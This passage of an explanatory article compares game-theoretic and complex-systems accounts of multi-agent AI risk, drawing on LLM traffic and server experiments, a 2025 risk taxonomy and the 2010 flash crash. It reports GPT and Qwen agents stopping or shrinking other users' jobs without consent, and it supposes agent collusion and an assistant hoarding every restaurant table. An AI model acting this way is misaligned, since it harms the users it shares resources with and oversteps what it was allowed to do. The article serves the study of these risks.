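# Complex-systems and game-theoretic framings of multi-agent AI risk

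## The two framings and the question between them

Multi-agent AI risk is the risk of harm that arises when AI agents interact, even if no single agent is faulty. An AI agent is a system that acts on someone's behalf with some independence, such as by making bookings, trading, driving or writing code. Researchers explain this kind of harm in two main ways. The game-theoretic framing traces it to the agents' objectives, information and options, and looks for outcomes in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behavior. The complex-systems framing traces it to the way many interacting parts adapt to one another over time, often without reaching a stable state. Many researchers use both framings, but they disagree about whether the complex-systems framing adds anything that a competent game theorist would not already have.

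### Fifty agents and two roads

A traffic experiment shows how the framings differ. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of one language model repeatedly choose between two identical roads. A road carrying n of the N drivers took 20 + 80n/N minutes, so every trip took 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent saw the rules, its own last five trips and a daily broadcast, which the experimenters varied.

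With no broadcast, the agents swung together from one road to the other and the typical trip took 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times brought that down to 71, and naming the less crowded road brought it to 64. When the experimenters added a sentence to the tip warning that many drivers were likely to see it and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on the same road and stayed there, at 95 minutes a trip. At a split of 47 to 3, any agent on the busy road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had changed roads, but hardly any did, even when the game ran to round 100.

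The lock-in depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned the same way under the warning but lost only about 3 and 5 minutes as a result. The original model averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning switched on. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting, locked onto one road even without the warning. Groups of 20 people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, and Ezaki and colleagues note that this may have encouraged second-guessing. The 95-minute result is therefore not a forecast for real traffic.

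But similar losses occur in less artificial settings. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated researchers whose separate agents shared one overnight computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best attainable value, compared with 64% when a single agent served all the researchers.

### The roads as a game

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and their payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does at every point where it might have to choose. A payoff is a number for how good a combination of strategies is for that player. In the road example, the players are the 50 agents, a strategy for one day is a choice of road, and an agent's payoff is the negative of its travel time.

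A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The even split is a Nash equilibrium because a driver who switched would become the 26th on the other road and arrive 1.6 minutes later. Players may also randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If all fifty drivers choose their road by tossing a fair coin, they are also in equilibrium, and their trips take 60.8 minutes on average.

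An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Game theorists see much multi-agent harm as equilibria of this kind. Their standard remedy is mechanism design, which the Mathematical Association of America (2007) described as the art of formulating a game's rules to achieve a specific outcome. A congestion charge is one example. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for laying the field's foundations (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

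The two roads differ from the Prisoners' Dilemma because an even split between them is both an equilibrium and the best result for the group. A designer who looked only at incentives would therefore find nothing to fix. A game theorist has two replies. The first is that the agents hold false beliefs. A driver who expects everybody else to leave the busy road is right to stay on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution concept for such cases, rationalizability, which requires only that a strategy be a best response to some belief the player could reasonably hold about the others. Staying on the busy road meets this requirement, but so does leaving it, and the concept does not explain why drivers would keep the false belief after a hundred rounds of contrary experience.

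The other reply, that the drivers meet repeatedly and repeated games can have far more equilibria than single ones, does not help here. A driver who tossed a coin every morning would average 60.8 minutes whatever the other 49 did, so a driver who averages 95 minutes cannot be playing an equilibrium strategy, whether over one round or a hundred.

### The roads as a complex system

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, defined a complex system as one "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way", a definition researchers still quote. He held that the whole is more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer what the whole will do. He added that one can believe in principle that the parts explain everything and still have to study the whole in practice. Kolt,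 Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply Simon's definition to AI and stress its unpredictability, its feedback loops and the way failures cascade between connected systems. They also stress emergence, meaning a property or behaviour of a group that none of its members shows alone.

The main mathematical tool is the dynamical system, a set of equations for how variables change over time. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its next input, which can amplify or damp a disturbance. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence real prices, which then become inputs to the next predictions.

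In the road experiment, the variable is the number of drivers on each road. Each day's split affects the travel times and the broadcast, and the agents' responses to these produce the next day's split. In one run without a broadcast, a split of 29 to 21 turned into 2 to 48 overnight, because all 29 drivers on the slower road switched at once and nearly everyone on the faster road stayed. When the broadcast carries a warning, this feedback loop maintains the imbalance. The broadcast names the empty road and warns of a rush to it, so the agents keep away and the road is empty again the next day. When the experimenters replaced the warning with plain travel times at round 31, the crowd first jumped to the other road, and within a few rounds trips had fallen from about 92 minutes to around 70. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the lock-in to the agents being copies of one model, which interpret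 a shared message in the same way.

Researchers who cannot solve such a system on paper often use an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many agents follow explicit rules. Ezaki and colleagues ran one for comparison, with simulated drivers who favoured whichever road their information suggested was faster. It was a poor guide to the language models' behaviour. Reporting travel times steadied the language models but made the simulated drivers oscillate, and the simulated drivers could not respond to a warning. Like equilibrium analysis, an off-the-shelf learning rule would have failed to predict the lock-in.

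### The 2025 taxonomy

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a 44-author report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest attempt to bring both framings into one scheme. It separates failure modes (the ways a group of agents can go wrong) from risk factors (the mechanisms that lead to those failures).

The failure modes differ in whether cooperation is wanted and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a driving model trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles was paired with one trained on Indian rules, and the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, which includes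 overfishing as well as war. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems grow more capable, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse.

By these definitions, the gridlocked roads count as conflict, because each agent's objective is to shorten its own trip. Those objectives don't make the loss inevitable, so the scheme also needs its second half, the risk factors. Hammond and colleagues describe the seven factors as "largely independent of the agents' precise incentives", and as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, a conflict might begin with private information, escalate through feedback and persist because the agents lack trust. They do not group the factors by discipline, but the literature they draw on for each makes its origin fairly clear.

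| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Main source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, which invites deception and failed bargains | Game theory and mechanism design |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make rigid threats | Game theory |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group | Complexity science |
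| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapting to one another set off runaway loops, cycles or chaos | Complexity science |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Complexity science |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour harmful traits | Evolutionary theory, including evolutionary game theory |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents create new attacks and new targets | Computer security |

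Selection pressures fit under either framing, because evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when agents copy or reproduce the more successful ones.

Hammond and colleagues write that, compared with earlier research agendas on cooperative AI, they add perspectives "beyond traditional game-theoretic paradigms", such as complex systems and security. They are more direct when discussing destabilising dynamics, where they write that equilibrium is a static notion and can fall short when agents keep adapting.

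However, game theory already covers some of the items on the list that are independent of the agents' exact incentives. Game theorists have studied information asymmetries and commitment problems for decades, and a fully specified game includes who knows what and who moves when, as well as the payoffs. The dispute is over network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, and partly over selection pressures. There was little evidence at the start, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy had not yet emerged.

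### Three senses of "adding something"

People who argue over whether these factors add anything to game theory often mean different things by "add". A factor might help describe something that a game cannot represent, help predict something that equilibrium analysis does not, or point to a remedy that someone studying only incentives would miss. These three senses are the standard for judging the evidence below on learning, pricing, selection and emergence.

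The claim that game theory cannot describe some situations is the hardest to defend, because games are so flexible. They can include sequential moves, hidden information, chance events and endless repetition. The warning on the roads is easy to add as a signal that every player receives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory, in the particular game or in the account of how the game corresponds to the world. A determined modeller can therefore nearly always find a game that fits after the event. Better candidates for situations that games cannot represent are those where it is unclear who the players are, for instance because a group has begun to act as an agent in its own right. Simon's definition does not require that games be unable to represent a system, only that the whole be hard to work out from the parts.

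The complex-systems framing is therefore best suited to prediction. The payoffs on the roads were identical under all four broadcasts, so an analyst who knew only the payoffs would have forecast the same equilibria each time, but trips ranged from 64 to 96 minutes. Equilibrium analysis can also fail by giving too many answers. There are about 126 trillion ways to divide 50 drivers evenly between two roads, all of them equilibria, and the concept of equilibrium includes no account of how the drivers would reach one. But the dynamical account deserves credit only if it correctly predicts outcomes before they are known, and the failure of the simulated drivers shows that it does not always do so.

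The answer matters most in practice when choosing remedies. In 20-agent groups on the roads, trips took 65 minutes when 5 agents got a warning and the rest got plain travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found something similar with computer servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to submit it to one of two servers, which could take six jobs and two jobs respectively. Once Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, all nine chose it, so only six jobs were completed when eight could have been. The experimenters later gave agents numbers without telling them what to do with them or changing their incentives. In groups of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite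 agents, giving each member a different number spread the requests across the servers and got more jobs done than giving every member the same number.

A game theorist could fairly object that both remedies already have a place in the field. Economists study information design, which means choosing who learns what, and Hammond and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlation devices, which send players signals that help them coordinate. This is a good objection to the claim that game theory has no place for such remedies, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that an analyst who saw that the agents' incentives already favoured spreading out would have had no reason to look for a remedy.

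## The case for game theory and mechanism design

Game theorists start their analysis with the individual agents. Developers build AI agents to pursue objectives, and more capable agents more reliably notice when another action would serve their objectives better. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that game-theoretic rationality may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes people. If they are right, the old objection that nobody calculates the way game theory assumes will weaken as AI improves.

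If an agent of this kind could do better by acting differently, sooner or later it would, and the outcome would change. A bad outcome that persists among such agents is therefore probably one in which no agent gains by deviating alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the political scientist James Fearon, who explained in this way why rational states sometimes fight wars. States cannot always make believable promises to keep the peace, and they have reasons to misrepresent private information such as their military strength.

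Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning AI agents with the different people they act for does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. To prevent it, someone has to change what the agents stand to gain, what they know or what they can commit to.

The same reasoning leads Hammond and colleagues to expect, though they do not present it as a measured trend, that more capable systems will miscoordinate less but may fight and collude more. Agents with identical objectives can solve most coordination problems by talking. One announces what it will do and the others fit in, because none of them has a reason to lie or disobey. Better communication should therefore remove most miscoordination, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. When objectives differ, each agent uses the same abilities for its own ends. Hammond and colleagues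 imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later, which does more harm than a less capable assistant could.

### Ten agents and a common pot

Suppose ten agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot. An organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they paid. Economists call this a public goods game. Each unit paid in becomes 3, of which the payer gets back 0.3. Contributing therefore leaves an agent 0.7 worse off however many others contribute, so nobody contributes and everybody gets 0. If all ten had contributed, each would have got 2. A lone free rider among nine contributors would get 2.7, and the nine would get 1.7 each.

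No agent here is malfunctioning, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing to repair. But the organiser can change the outcome by fining every agent that does not contribute. With a fine of f, not contributing yields 0.3k − f, which is worse than contributing whenever f is above 0.7. Contributing is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the others do. With a fine of 0.71, all ten contribute, each gets 2 and nobody pays the fine, whereas with a fine of 0.69 each agent would still do better by not contributing.

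Mechanism design is at its best in a case like this, where the organiser knows the threshold before running anything. The organiser also needs to assume almost nothing about how the agents learn or reason, except that they avoid an option that is worse in every case.

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a group loses when its members act in their own interest. It is the best total the group could achieve divided by its total in the worst equilibrium, or the inverse for costs such as travel times. Including the unit each agent starts with, the ten agents have a total of 10 if nobody contributes and 30 if everybody does, so the price of anarchy is 3. A fine above 0.7 lowers it to 1, its minimum.

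An upper limit on the price of anarchy holds for every equilibrium, so the designer need not guess which one the agents will reach, but it does not hold outside equilibrium. On the two roads, a driver who tosses a coin is guaranteed an average of 60.8 minutes, so no driver does worse than that in any equilibrium. The best possible average is 60 minutes, which makes the price of anarchy about 1.01. The agents that received the warning were not in equilibrium, and they took 95 minutes. Researchers have extended some of these limits to agents that are still learning, provided the learning meets a no-regret guarantee, but agents that stay on the slow road for a hundred rounds do not meet it.

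### When the designer lacks information

The fine works because the organiser can see who paid. But the rules often have to depend on something only the agents know, such as how urgently each needs a computing slot, and every agent has a reason to exaggerate.

The revelation principle, which economists worked out in the 1970s, narrows the range of rules a designer in this position needs to search. For any set of rules and any equilibrium of the agents' play under them, there is a simpler set of rules that produces the same results. Under the simpler rules, each agent just reports its private information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

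An auction shows why. Two agents submit sealed bids for a slot, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Each knows what the slot is worth to itself and believes that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The organiser could instead ask both agents for their values and promise to bid half the reported value on each agent's behalf. Lying would only replace an agent's preferred bid with a worse one, so the agent has no reason to lie. In the general proof, the organiser likewise carries out whatever strategies the agents would have used.

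Economists call a result incentive compatible if no agent would rather lie about its private information when the others are honest. By the revelation principle, a designer can find out whether any rules could achieve a result by checking only the rules that ask for honest reports. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this reasoning in 1983 to prove that, when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary and unsubsidised scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade. A designer of markets for AI agents who knows the theorem need not search for such a scheme. However, honest reporting is only one equilibrium of the simpler rules, and the agents may find another.

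### Meeting again

Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes keep cooperating without an organiser. Suppose that after each round of the pot game there is a probability δ of another round, and that every agent contributes until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again. An agent that keeps contributing gets 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). One that stops gets 2.7 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is therefore better if δ is above 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26, as long as the agents can see who contributed.

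The folk theorem generalises this result. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could together hold it to.

This generality is also a problem for a designer, because the folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. At a δ of 0.8, the same threat can keep any group of four or more agents contributing while the rest free-ride forever. There are 848 such groups, and universal free-riding is still an equilibrium.

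### Agents that can read each other

Software agents might be able to show each other their reasoning in a form that can be checked, which people cannot do. Much of the game theory written specifically about AI is about the consequences of this ability.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to play on their behalf, where every program can read the text of the others. In a Prisoners' Dilemma played only once, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program, because the other player's program would defect in response. In the pot example, each of the ten programs would contribute only if all ten were identical. Without any fine or second round, an agent that submitted a different program would get at most 0 instead of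 2.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can produce folk-theorem outcomes in a single round. Each program checks the others in turn and, if it finds one that differs, joins in whatever play holds that player's payoff lowest. This approach is brittle because two programs that behave identically will punish each other if they differ by a single comment. DiGiovanni and Clifton report a similar objection from earlier critics. Programs could instead simulate each other rather than compare texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the range of outcomes that simulation can reach, but proves that it cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

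DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the same idea to private information. In their example, one country demands a share of disputed territory without knowing whether its rival's army is strong. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn where its defences are weakest, and the first country could then attack there. A strong rival therefore refuses inspection, and the two go to war if the first country thought a strong army unlikely enough. Now suppose each side can delegate its decisions to a device that reveals private information only to another device committed to the agreed settlement. The rival can then prove its strength safely. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such devices can support every efficient outcome in equilibrium, including some that are not incentive compatible, because the other side verifies the information rather than trusting a report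 of it.

They present this as an upper limit on how well transparent agents could cooperate. In 2023 they wrote that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described many of the results in this area as very much theoretical.

The power to commit can also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other side has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Game theory can account for this failure, but more commitment power is not enough on its own to prevent it.

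### Which equilibrium?

The 848 groups of contributors illustrate the theory's main internal weakness. Many games have many equilibria, and a prediction that allows all of them may rule out very little. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that no procedure for choosing an action in such games is generally accepted. Game theorists have several replies.

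Thomas Schelling proposed that players coordinate by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone for reasons the payoffs do not capture. Two people who have lost each other in a city, for example, may both go to the main station. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that many games have no single obvious equilibrium, though they accept that some do. Similar AI agents should easily settle on the same focal point, but this helps only when they need to do the same thing. In the server experiment, where agents needed to spread out, Ezaki and colleagues found that giving every GPT-6.1 Sol agent the same number lowered the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 5.12, whereas giving them different numbers raised it to 7.25.

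Another reply is to tighten the definition of equilibrium so that fewer equilibria qualify. The best-known refinement, subgame perfection, discards equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. It does not reduce the number of equilibria in the repeated pot game, where the threat to stop contributing is credible because no agent gains by resuming contributions alone once they have stopped. Other refinements can select a single equilibrium that is a poor one. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries that each decide whether to claim a desert by force. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they go to war and each gets −3. If identical players are required to behave identically, the only equilibrium is for each country to claim the desert with probability 1/4, which leads to war with probability 1/16.

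A third group of theorists proposes that designers choose an equilibrium on principle and build that choice into their agents. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each should get the same fraction of the most it could get. Both rules sound fair, but they can give different answers. If two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time and the second can use at most 50, Nash's rule gives them 50 each, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives the first about 67 and the second 33. If the first agent's developer has adopted Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the second's has adopted Nash's, the agents will demand 117 hours between them. This approach, called normative selection, therefore works if developers coordinate on a principle, which is itself a problem of equilibrium selection, though perhaps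 one that people can solve in advance. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on normative selection, but acknowledge that it is contentious whether the right equilibrium can always be identified.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a way to avoid the choice. Suppose each country delegates the decision about the desert to a representative. Each representative could also leave the army at home, but no sensible one would, because this would expose the country to invasion. The two governments agree to instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as being as bad as war. Each instruction binds only if the other government gives the same one. The representatives face the same pattern of payoffs as before and should therefore make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they still clash, but each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.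 In the equilibrium where each claims the desert a quarter of the time, the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The agreement cannot hurt either country, even if the representatives would not have played that equilibrium.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off however the original game would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to comparing sets of rules, so a designer can sometimes show that a mechanism is better without predicting which equilibrium its users will reach.

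The guarantee depends on the assumption that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. The road experiment gives some reason to doubt that language models do this. They behaved very differently under broadcasts that left every payoff unchanged, although the broadcasts also changed what the agents knew.

When several safe improvements are available, the players have to agree on one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common than under earlier methods. It also tended to make agreement harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

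*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs safe improvements from programs that renegotiate whenever their original choices would have led to a wasteful outcome. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper also identifies conditions under which every agent would prefer the same improvement. These include that the agents commit simultaneously and that they can verify how the other side would have acted in different circumstances. The Center's researchers want to relax both conditions.

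### Does the incentive account predict the size of a loss?

The experiments in *Worse Together* suit this question because the agents served users with different goals and shared a limited resource. Paliskara and colleagues wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each, normally running every scenario 20 times per arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. In a merge queue, four programmers each wanted a code fix tested and merged before a release deadline. In a clinic, urgent patients needed places in a full calendar. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request.

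The table gives the two Claude models' scores as a percentage of the best achievable score, for teams whose agents could message each other and for a single coordinator serving everyone.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent per user | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
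| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not send messages did far worse on the computing budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

Incentives predict the direction of these gaps. An agent that holds back its own user's jobs takes the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit, much as in the pot game. Incentives also suggest that larger groups will do worse. If a pot triples, a contributor gets back 0.75 of each unit contributed in a group of 4 but only 0.19 in a group of 16. Larger teams did score lower on the computing budget.

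The size of the gaps is harder to explain. Paliskara and colleagues compared the teams with a coordinator and with the best possible plan, not with an equilibrium, so there is no prediction to compare with the 34-point gap between Opus 5's team and its coordinator. In the pot game, strict equilibrium analysis would predict no contributions in groups of either 4 or 16, and so no difference between them.

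Much of what went wrong does not look like self-interest either. Sonnet 5 reached only 32% on the computing budget when one agent served everyone, so most of the shortfall from the best plan arose without rival agents. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of 4 to 25% in teams of 16. An agent intent on getting its own user's work done would presumably have tried something. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, as a game theorist might expect. But Opus 5 never did so under the same rules, and the runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group.

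In the personal-assistant setting, teams failed partly because agents ordered before reading their messages. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message was in that agent's working context at the time of the order in only 47% to 67%. When the experimenters blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

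The clinic results are the strongest evidence that incentives do not determine the size of the loss. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Although each agent still served its own caller, scores rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5's teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5's, well above the coordinators' original scores.

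A game theorist can answer that these instructions did change the game. A language model's objectives come only from its training and its prompt, so an order not to put off urgent patients arguably changes what the agent is trying to achieve. In the merge queue, telling the agents which fixes the release manager valued most changed their information, and it raised Opus 5's teams to about the level they reached when they also had a team leader. Game theorists recommend both kinds of change. But if an analyst has to watch how agents behave under each prompt before writing down their objectives, the analyst cannot use those objectives to predict whether a team will lose 10 points or 34.

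## The case for complex-systems methods, alone or joined to game theory

An analyst who has to watch agents before writing down their objectives could instead study the behaviour directly. Researchers who favour complex-systems methods do this. They start with how each agent reacts to what it sees, allow the agents to differ, specify which agents are linked, and follow the group over time. They think the path a group takes matters as well as where it settles, and that a group can fail even when each of its parts works well.

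### The argument from economics

Economists have argued about equilibrium analysis for decades. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute calls the alternative complexity economics. His paper *Complexity economics* (2013) starts from a loop in which people's actions create overall patterns, such as prices, and people then react to those patterns. Economists made the loop manageable by looking only for equilibria, in which people's actions already fit the pattern they create. Arthur includes classical game theory in this description and thinks the simplification achieved a great deal. But he objects that a theorist who assumes equilibrium cannot see anything that happens while people adjust, such as learning, innovation or a short-lived panic.

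Arthur gives two reasons to expect constant adjustment. New technologies create demand for further technologies, so one disruption leads to another. People also often have no basis for assigning probabilities to future events, especially when those events depend on others who are equally unsure. An investor in a new technology does not know how well it will work, how governments will regulate it or who else will enter the market. Arthur argues that such a problem has no optimal answer for a perfectly rational agent to find, so people make guesses, act on them and replace the ones that fail.

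Arthur also uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. He reasons that if an economy resembles a running program, anyone who says it will settle down has to justify the claim. This analogy is weaker than the rest of his argument, because Turing's result covers programs in general, and a particular program may be easy to predict. Arthur accepts that the real economy is highly structured and that parts of it stay close to equilibrium.

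Arthur tested his approach in a simulated stock market he built with the computer scientist John Holland. They took a model by Robert Lucas, in which identical investors price a stock from its fluctuating earnings, and replaced the investors with small programs. Each program had its own forecasting rules, dropped the ones that did badly and tried new ones. The economist Thomas Sargent bet that prices would move to Lucas's solution. They seemed to at first, Arthur recalled in *Some Background to Complexity Economics* (2023), but a closer comparison revealed bubbles, crashes and alternating spells of calm and volatility. The programs also traded with each other, which Lucas's investors never did, because identical investors all want to buy or all want to sell. Sargent was roughly right about price levels, but the crashes would matter more to someone studying risk.

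The path of events matters most when early success makes further success more likely. Arthur's example is a payment service that becomes more useful as more of a user's friends join. One firm may end up with most of the market, and small early events determine which one. An equilibrium analysis can list the possible winners, but identifying the actual winner requires knowing the history. In *Foundations of Complexity Economics* (2021), Arthur counts this dependence on history among the main differences between the two approaches.

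The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos debated the merits of equilibrium for eight years before writing *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) together. They agree that it has real advantages. People, unlike atoms, reason about each other's reasoning, and equilibrium represents this compactly. A modeller who gives up perfect rationality has to choose among endless kinds of imperfect rationality. A rule that merely describes past behaviour can also fail when policy changes. Economists once observed that inflation and output rose together, which suggested that governments could raise output by printing money. But workers eventually notice that prices are rising along with their wages, and in the 1970s inflation rose while output fell. Simulations of AI agents could fail in the same way if their rules are fitted to the agents'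 past behaviour.

Farmer and Geanakoplos also describe specific failings of equilibrium theory. Markets are traditionally said to reach equilibrium because prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand, but this process can cycle forever. The theory also cannot predict how long a market takes to correct a wrong price, because in equilibrium there are no wrong prices. Some of its predictions also look false. If prices moved only in response to news, the largest movements should come on days with big news, but Cutler, Poterba and Summers found that most of the 100 largest daily movements in the S&P share index over 40 years came on days with no discernible news.

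Farmer and Geanakoplos see little reason to trust equilibrium models when conditions change too fast for agents to learn how their situation works. AI agents may often face such conditions, since developers replace models within months and each new model changes the environment for the others.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The standard example of automated systems failing together is the US flash crash, in which share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account by two US regulators begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

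At first, other traders absorbed the sales. They included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and there were buy orders left for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed and soon began to recover, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) reports that some were at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

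The selling program was part of a feedback loop. Its pace depended on trading volume, so it sold faster whenever other traders reacted to the fall by trading more, even if they were also selling. The same rule might have done little harm on a day when extra volume meant extra buyers.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every regular E-mini transaction during stock market hours on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which made up about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days. The relationship between these traders' purchases and price movements did not change when prices fell. They kept their holdings small, as usual, and together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, however, investors building up large positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than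 similar investors bought. Shortly before the trading pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. Keeping their holdings small protected each of these traders on ordinary days, but it left the market short of buyers during the crash. A 2014 draft of the paper concluded that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

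Incentives can explain much of the same event. A trader who sells in a hurry lowers the price that everyone else can get, and one who stops buying makes the market more fragile, but neither pays for the damage. Economists call such costs to others externalities. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Huang and Wang's 2008 equilibrium model, in which being constantly ready to buy is costly. Traders therefore take on too little risk to absorb a sudden wave of selling, and only a steep fall in price attracts enough buyers. The small holdings of the high-frequency traders fit this model well. The data fit Weill's 2007 equilibrium model less well, because intermediaries in that model do not add to their holdings while the price is dropping, but in 2010 they bought as prices fell.

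Game theorists can explain the suddenness as something like a bank run. Suppose each of ten traders gains 1 by continuing to buy if at least six of the other nine also continue, loses 3 if fewer do, and gets 0 by withdrawing. All ten continuing is an equilibrium, and so is all ten withdrawing. A trader does better by withdrawing if it thinks there is less than a three-in-four chance that enough others will continue. A moderate loss of confidence can therefore empty the market, even though all ten would have been better off continuing. The five-second pause makes sense on either account, because it interrupted the feedback loop and gave traders time to see whether others would come back.

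In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) tried to produce flash crashes from trading rules alone. In their agent-based model, slow traders trade at regular intervals and either follow the trend or bet that the price will return to the asset's underlying value. Fast traders act only after the price has moved by more than a set amount. They match the size of their orders to the volume on offer and are equally likely to buy or sell.

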